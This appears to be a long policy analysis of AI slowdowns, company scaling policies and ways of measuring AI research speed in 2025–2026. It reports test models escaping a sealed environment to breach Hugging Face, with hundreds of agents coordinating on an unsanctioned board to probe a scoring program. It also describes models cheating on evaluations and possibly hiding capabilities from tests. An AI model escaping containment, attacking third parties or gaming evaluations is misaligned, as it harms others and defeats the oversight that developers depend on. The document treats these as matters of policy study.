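| 10% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.36 | Build now |
| 10% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.64 | Halt, then build |
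| 30% | 10% | −0.80 | −0.52 | Never build |
| 30% | 80% | −0.80 | 0.32 | Halt, then build |

Consider three people who all put the danger at 30%. One expects AI to automate alignment research and thinks ten years would expose 80% of the flaws, so she wants a halt with a fixed term. Another thinks ten years would expose a tenth of them and fifty years most of them, so he wants the halt to last until scientists are satisfied. The third agrees with Yampolskiy and wants a permanent ban. None of them would build now, so all three could support the same call to stop. At 10%, pessimism about research instead favors building now, because someone who thinks a halt would teach people almost nothing expects the delay to do more harm than good.

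Governments would find it easier to agree on a halt if they shared the same uncertainty about whether alignment is solvable. Suppose two governments both put the danger at 30% and think ten years of research is equally likely to expose 10% of the flaws or 80%. They expect to know which is true by the end. If the research goes badly, they can choose not to build, which is worth 0, and if it goes well, they gain 0.32. The halt is therefore worth 0.16 on average, more than building now or banning superintelligence forever. Both would want a halt with a review at the end, provided that it stopped everyone else too, a condition that the game models of a moratorium also require.

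If each government was instead confident of a different answer, they might still sign the same text. The optimistic one would expect a clause requiring scientific consensus to cause a delay of a few years, while the pessimistic one would expect something close to a permanent ban. Under the draft agreement, they would discover the difference at a review conference, when one proposed ending the halt and the other refused. The optimistic government could then withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. If it tried to build a superintelligence anyway, the draft would allow the other government to sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them.

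## Company promises to act when a danger threshold is reached

Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous has little reason to accept an immediate halt, but might accept an if-then commitment, whose restrictions begin only if the danger appears. The developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model has a specified capability, and to delay the model's release or further development until those safeguards are ready.

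Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the example of a model that can guide a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. With the model's help, someone with, for example, a college education, $50,000 and six months but no relevant expertise would have more than a 10% chance of success. The developer may release such a model only if even determined users would reliably fail to get this help from it. It must also store the model where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

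People who disagree about when this capability will arrive can accept the same promise, because those who think it will arrive late, or not at all, expect the promise to require little more than running tests.

They would still have to agree that the capability is dangerous and that the safeguards are adequate. Agreement is fairly easy for advice on weapons, which almost everyone fears, but harder for AI that automates AI research, because the case for fearing it is a long theoretical argument of the kind the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration distrusted. Karnofsky adds that these commitments do not suit harms that build up through many small incidents.

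### The first policies

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies by the time his paper appeared a year later. Anthropic and OpenAI tied specific safeguards to specific capability levels, while Google DeepMind planned to choose safeguards case by case. Karnofsky discloses in the paper that he is married to Anthropic's president.

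At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. As a last resort, they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company would choose its own thresholds, with input from governments and others it trusted.

Karnofsky saw such promises as prototypes for regulation, which he thought might be possible within about two years. He did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company policies have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws make leading developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but that requirement doesn't commit rival companies to the same threshold.

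### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped this promise when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons. First, the company had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other developers and governments to act, but it found a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had clearly approached a threshold and nobody could tell whether they had passed it. Second, governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for later levels by itself. RAND had concluded that security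 against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

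Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their precautions.

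Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay if it doubts that its competitors have strong precautions. Suppose there are three relevant competitors and Anthropic is 90% sure, independently, that each has strong precautions. It is then only 73% sure that all three do, which it might not consider strong evidence. If every company made the same conditional promise, they could all be willing to delay without any of them being obliged to. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

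Critics objected when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt the company. One was that it had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering biological content. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices.

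Karnofsky defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He had recommended such escape clauses himself in 2024. He is right that the original promise was weaker than many readers thought, but that is also a reason for rivals to discount any promise of this kind. Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic sometimes chooses restraint, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down needs to know whether Anthropic will choose it again.

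Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress instead of making firm commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Public goals can speed up useful work, but the company doesn't have to stop anything if it misses one.

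### Setting the threshold

Developers have to describe a dangerous capability before they have seen it, and they often change the description later. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require those safeguards, and it made the threshold a checkpoint that would prompt more testing.

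The threshold for automated AI research has been harder to define. Version 3.4 counts it as met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, as long as automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

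In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the doubling in its threshold applied to progress in AI, not to researchers' productivity. In July it considered a case in which progress without AI's help slows to half its former rate and AI then doubles it, bringing it back to where it was. The company decided that this would not meet the threshold, even though AI would have doubled the speed of research. Anthropic says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

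These changes may all be honest corrections, but an outsider cannot easily tell a correction from an excuse. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a test, which is to ask what triggers people would have chosen in 2020. It suggests that these would have included AI that deceives people or pretends to share their aims. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and no pause followed. People in 2020 may have known too little to choose good triggers, but people choosing triggers for the models of 2030 have the same problem.

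### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's account of its position changed quickly in November 2026. On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models had been low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

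Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares Anthropic's statements about the threshold. The company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published test results for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged, with stated uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

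Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of research. But the difference affects the company's duties. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get an outside review if it heavily redacts a risk report on a model that has crossed the threshold. It could say that it had met the threshold while none of its existing models had. The duty to delay does cover models it is about to develop, but only if it has the required evidence about its competitors.

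On 30 November Anthropic announced a pause of its own. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had caused the delay and that the company had acted "proactively".

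Anthropic paused nine months after removing its general promise to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes such measures as voluntary first steps towards laws he would like to see, though he still rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. The pause is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic removed the promise only so that it could race. But other developers can't plan around the pause, because Anthropic alone decides when it has made enough progress to resume.

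### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades dangerous capabilities. In the version Karnofsky describes, OpenAI graded each model low, medium, high or critical after accounting for its safeguards. It could release only models graded medium or below, and continue developing only those graded high or below.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused any internal work on the model that was not being done under stronger controls. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's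 most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

In August, OpenAI restricted its own work only because it was unsure about the capability. In September, it was certain of the capability but went ahead with a release, relying on safeguards to keep users from accessing it. Even the 2024 rules could have allowed this if the safeguards were good enough to lower Astra's score to medium. The outcome would then depend on how well the refusals work, and developers have not yet found a way to make models refuse harmful requests reliably. A rival that expected OpenAI to halt at "Critical" would have misread the commitment.

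### What a test can show

The most direct test of whether a model can help a novice make a weapon would be to have novices try, which is dangerous and illegal. Karnofsky describes safer substitutes, such as laboratory exercises with a harmless microbe, but these are slow and expensive. Most developers use quick tests that are easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test probably cannot do the harder task, but passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because a model may answer every question and still be unable to guide someone through the work.

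Suppose that before the test, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the dangerous capability. The developer can then update that figure as follows:

| Assumptions about the test | Chance of the capability if the model passes | Chance if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models always pass; 20% of incapable ones do | 68% | 0% |
| Capable models always pass; 90% of incapable ones do | 32% | 0% |
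| Capable models deliberately fail half the time; 20% of incapable ones pass | 52% | 21% |

As models improve, even those without the dangerous capability start to pass the test, and it stops being useful. Anthropic reached this point with biology. Its models passed most of its quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

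The last row of the table describes a model that recognises a test and hides what it can do. If models can do this, a model that fails a test may still have the capability. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". The problem gets worse once AI does much of the company's research, because the systems suspected of hiding capabilities may then produce much of the evidence about themselves.

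A model can also fail a test unintentionally because the testers did not find the right instructions or give it the right tools. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the company must act when a model comes near the dangerous capability. Anthropic's first policy set the buffer at a sixfold increase in a model's effective scale, counting both more computing and better methods. The company removed this figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

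### Which way doubt counts

Developers can rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it matters what they assume when they don't know. A cautious rule treats the capability as present until someone rules it out, while a permissive rule treats it as absent until someone demonstrates it. Anthropic has used both. From October 2024, its policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Version 3.4 of the policy counts the threshold for automated research as met only if the company determines that it is. METR's finding that the July models had "plausibly" crossed a threshold would have triggered a duty under the cautious rule, but not under the permissive one.

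Anthropic was finding the cautious rule harder to satisfy. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force. But it admitted that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which is roughly what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

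The better rule depends on how burdensome the required action is. Suppose that failing to act on a real danger does 20 units of harm, and that adding filters to a model is a burden equivalent to 1 unit. Filters are worthwhile if the chance that the model has the dangerous capability is above 5%. If the required action is a long pause with a burden of 10 units, the chance has to be above 50%. At 30%, a developer should therefore add filters but not pause. If competitors would release the same capability anyway, so that pausing alone prevented only half the harm, a pause would just break even if the developer were certain of the danger. If they all paused together, pausing would again be worthwhile above 50%.

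These figures fit what the companies have done. When Anthropic was unsure whether biological capabilities were present, it assumed they were and added the required safeguards in May 2025, a burden it considered reasonable. It withdrew the more burdensome duty to halt. Applying the cautious rule to light safeguards and the permissive rule to a halt may be sensible for a single company, but then the strongest measures come last and need the most evidence.

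The cautious rule is also weak as a means of coordination, because a company that acts on doubt has no proof to show others. Anthropic says its own uncertainty left it with a weak case that others should act. A company that follows the permissive rule would have better proof, but may get it too late. Companies could avoid this problem by agreeing on the cautious rule beforehand, so that they would all have to act on the same doubt.

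They would also have to agree on what counts as ruling a danger out. Even if they agreed that its chance must be below 5%, one company might conclude from a set of tests that the chance was 2% and another that it was 30%, so somebody has to decide between them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. The board and an oversight trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers would create much of the risk anyway. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually judge the safety arguments of all leading developers.

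### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same choice about where to put the burden of proof. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities advance quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

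Some people think governments should wait for evidence before restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. Companies also control much of the evidence and can choose what to release. The paper compares this with the tobacco industry, which used calls for more research to delay regulation. It recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reporting.

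Tobacco is an imperfect comparison, because researchers could count deaths from smoking, whereas a loss of control over AI has not happened. But the recommendation for independent assessments does not depend on the comparison. Someone who thinks the danger is small can support the assessments and expect them to find little, just as a sceptic can accept an if-then commitment. The main objection is the cost to companies, which would be much lower than the cost of a halt.

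Another group of researchers proposed that governments draw up a "blueprint" in advance, matching possible capabilities and harms to policy responses. The newsletter Transformer pointed out in November 2024 that this is much like an if-then commitment. A government with a blueprint would know what to do once it had the evidence, but it would still have to decide whether a condition had been met. So it would also benefit from rules that produce evidence.

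METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to share such evidence. The company gave METR confidential data and let it reach its own conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk. Rivals and governments can therefore read METR's conclusion but can examine little of the evidence behind it.

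## The 2026 proposals to slow AI research, and the problem of measuring its speed

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause partly because a company that stops alone lets the least careful companies determine how fast the field moves. In the second half of 2026, people at the leading AI companies publicly called for a coordinated slowdown, or at least for preparations for one. An agreement to slow down would require a way to measure how fast AI research is going, and the existing measures conflict.

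### A request for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing this work. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

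*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; 267 signed anonymously. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a rough tally in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He called xAI's absence conspicuous. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

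The signatories had very different views of the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must slow down a "deadly race" to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, who had criticised the 2025 statement on superintelligence for lacking detail, had since joined OpenAI. He signed but said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary.

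They could all sign because preparing to slow down requires much less sacrifice than slowing down. Suppose that developing the tools means giving up 1 unit of value and that having them in an emergency would save 100. Anyone who puts the chance of an emergency above 1% should want the tools. If an immediate slowdown meant giving up 20 units to save the same 100, only people who put the chance above 20% would want it.

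The signatories achieved this breadth by leaving out how large the danger is, what would trigger a slowdown and how much to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that they had obscured a dispute between experts who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2% to 20% and those who put it above 90%. He also thought most readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous, but thinks this was the right choice because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. The disagreement will return when somebody has to decide whether to use the tools.

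### The breach of Hugging Face

Two weeks before the statement appeared, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of two systems, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, in what it believed was a sealed environment. According to Nolan, the models found a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

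OpenAI first described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on tasks) that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring program worked. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to such a board, and noticed this only after the attack.

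Anthropic had already argued in June, before the breach, that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development. The breach made the request to prepare for a slowdown more urgent, because it showed that a leading company could lose track of its own systems. Mowshowitz would previously have considered it premature to force laboratories to slow down, but after the breach he thought that OpenAI in particular might have to halt and fix severe alignment problems.

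The breach provides evidence about control, but almost none about how fast AI research is accelerating. Even a government that believed progress was slow could have concluded from the breach that companies need better containment.

### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the July statement and called for an actual slowdown. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

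Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out attacks, so he expects research during a delay to expose many more flaws than it would have in 2023. He thinks an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the danger.

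His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

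Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The remaining steps need other parties to take part, and the second may also need a change in the law, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes Amodei suggesting that companies start setting voluntary standards while legislators work.

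The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects the replies. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too, without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis said the direction was right and recommended an industry-wide standards body, which Google DeepMind had already proposed. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported independent auditors but did not want a handful of companies to control AI.

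These replies partly answer Grace's question about what stops the heads of the leading companies from settling the matter. Within days of Amodei's essay, all four executives she had named publicly favoured a slower pace. That supports her view that their willingness was easier to get than pessimists thought. But they had agreed only on observers and a general direction, and nobody had specified a speed.

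David Sacks, a technology investor and frequent critic of Amodei, used a question much like Grace's to criticize the companies. If they did not want to build superintelligence, he wrote, they could agree not to build it, without demanding regulation first. A company may sincerely prefer a joint slowdown and still lose by slowing down alone, which weakens his objection. The objection is stronger where the companies could make and police an agreement among themselves.

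### Incumbents and the American lead

Other critics suspected that the leading companies wanted to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called their request for relief from competition law "a cartel by any other name". Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

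Whether a slowdown favours incumbents depends on its terms. Under a common ceiling on capability, only companies near the ceiling would have to slow down, and Cohere could catch up. If the rule instead limited how fast each company could improve, the leader would keep its lead for as long as the rule lasted. Resident auditors and safety committees also cost a small company more in proportion to its income. Gomez's objection is therefore strong against rate limits and expensive safety procedures, but weak against a common ceiling.

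Critics also fear that the United States would lose its lead over China. Amodei shares this concern and wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and to American models while companies slow down. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. This helps preserve the lead only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work.

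### The White House accord and a waiting period

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent board committee are to provide further checks.

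Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not appoint a common auditor or choose a single testing method, although the companies are to meet regularly to set standards. A company can meet all these terms while developing AI as fast as it likes. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

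Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, proposed a more definite limit. By then he favoured a law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, resident evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. The speed limit he recommended would have a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times.

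If each model had to wait before it could help improve the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The 14-day wait would add at most 14% to a round that takes a company 100 days, but as much as 70% if AI shortened the round to 20 days. The rule would therefore have little effect at today's speeds and more as self-improvement accelerates. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the older model could keep working during the wait.

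AI Futures Project had proposed a stricter version in August, which would let companies use an AI for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. AI Futures Project suggests that people who doubt AI will soon accelerate its own development might accept such a rule because they would expect it to make little difference. As with a duty that begins at a stated capability, the parties would not have to agree on timing, but auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

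The companies had also begun to admit evaluators by the end of November. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not fully delivered the employee-like access that was promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Evaluators need to see a company's unreleased models to judge how fast it is progressing.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then has a model attempt them and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours, however long the model takes.

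In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 17-fold in a year.

By spring 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at more than half of even the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than any in the set, so METR has to estimate it by extending the curve beyond the data.

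As a simplified example, suppose a model completes 95% of one-hour tasks, and the suite also has 20 tasks of 16 hours, the longest available. If the model completes 12 of those 20, a curve through the two results crosses 50% at 25 hours, which is the model's time horizon. If it completes 14, the horizon is 49 hours, and if it completes 16, it is 189 hours, so four more successes multiply the estimate by more than seven. METR needs longer tasks to make the estimate more stable, but tasks that occupy a skilled person for weeks take a long time to write, and METR has to pay people to attempt them.

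### One model with three horizons

In June 2026 METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later. The result depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Cheating includes exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours under a treatment in between. It did not consider these figures robust.

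The simplified example can produce a similar spread. Suppose the model honestly completes 11 of the 20 longest tasks, cheats on five and fails four. Its horizon is 20 hours if cheating counts as failure and 189 hours if it counts as success. If METR leaves out the five cheating attempts, the model has completed 11 of 15 tasks and its horizon is 68 hours.

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheated did not do the work, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability. But it might have done the work if cheating had been impossible, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate that ability. Counting cheating as failure would also have a perverse effect under a rule that limits speed, because a company whose models cheated more would seem to be progressing more slowly, and one that trained its models to be honest might seem to have accelerated.

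Whether progress sped up depends on which of the three figures is used. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol about ten months later, the horizon grew from 3.6 hours to 11.3, 71 or 270 hours. The lowest figure implies that it doubled about every six months, half as fast as the earlier trend of doubling every 89 days. The middle figure implies doubling every 2.3 months and the highest every 1.6 months, both faster than the trend. METR has since corrected some recent values downwards by up to 20%, which is far too little to reconcile these results.

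### Other measures of speed

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A new model can get a score without taking every test, because Epoch estimates test difficulty and model ability together. Epoch can add harder tests as the old ones become too easy, so the index has no fixed ceiling. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. On this index, progress accelerated in 2024 and has been fairly steady since.

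Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the share doesn't measure research speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 35% faster. The speedup would be smaller if Claude's part took time, and larger if Claude also helped with the other 74%.

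The doubling threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends more directly on speed, and METR's November finding put the company close to it. But companies would often learn of a doubling late. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year and each reading has a typical error of 2 points. After three months, doubled progress would have added only 3.75 points more than normal, which measurement error could easily explain. After six months the difference would be 7.5 points, which is fairly clear evidence, but by then the models would have improved by a normal year's worth.

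OpenAI's results on real research tasks suggest less acceleration. Ramez Naam reads them as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). Help Net Security reported the same month that OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Such tasks are closer to actual research than most tests are, but they reflect one company's work and tools. A company can also speed up its research without better scores on these tasks by running many more agents at once.

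### One rule and several verdicts

Suppose that companies had agreed in 2025 to go "no faster than last year", and that inspectors checked them in autumn 2026:

| Measure | Earlier speed | Recent speed | Faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, cheating counted as failure | Doubling every 2.9 months | Every 6 months | No |
| METR's time horizon, intermediate treatment | Doubling every 2.9 months | Every 2.3 months | Yes |
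| METR's time horizon, cheating counted as success | Doubling every 2.9 months | At least every 1.6 months | Yes, by far |
| Epoch's index | About 15 points a year | About 16 points a year | Slightly, if at all |
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 | Yes, if the share stands for speed |
| METR's review of Anthropic | Anthropic's own earlier rate | Almost twice that rate | Yes |
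| OpenAI's research tasks, as Naam reads them | No rate stated | Flat | No |

Some of these results are compatible, since one company can accelerate while the industry does not. But if a company were accused of breaking the rule, both it and its accuser could find a respectable measure that supported their case. The parties would have to choose a measure, and a way of scoring cheating, before they knew what result each choice would give.

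They would also have to define "faster". If a time horizon grows from four hours to 16 in one year and from 16 to 64 in the next, it doubles twice each year, so its speed measured in doublings is constant. Measured in hours, its speed quadruples, because it gains 12 hours in the first year and 48 in the second. Whether progress counts as faster also depends on the baseline year. On Epoch's index, progress in 2026 was about as fast as in 2025 but nearly twice as fast as in 2023. If each year's limit were the previous year's speed, one year of unchecked acceleration would permanently raise the limit.

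A measure based on released models can also miss progress inside companies. Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models in November, and if every company did the same, public scores would stop rising even if internal models kept improving. Inspectors would need to test unreleased models, which is one reason Amodei treats resident evaluators as the basis for everything else. Inspectors could discover what companies already know about their progress, but this would not settle which speed is safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the safe speed is the speed at which safety improves, and none of these measures tracks that.

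### Limits on what goes in

Governments could avoid measuring capabilities by limiting the inputs to AI research, especially computing power. Auditors can count chips and check what the chips are running. A company can also obey such a limit exactly, but it often cannot predict how capable a model will be before training it.

AI Futures Project suggests requiring leading companies to use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for improving capabilities. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause. To keep companies from passing off capability work as safety research, the proposal would make them publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that cheated would then pay for discoveries that its competitors could use. Companies would also have to promise not to train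 on customers' data or buy data generated by outside AI systems, because the computing they sold could otherwise come back to them as training data.

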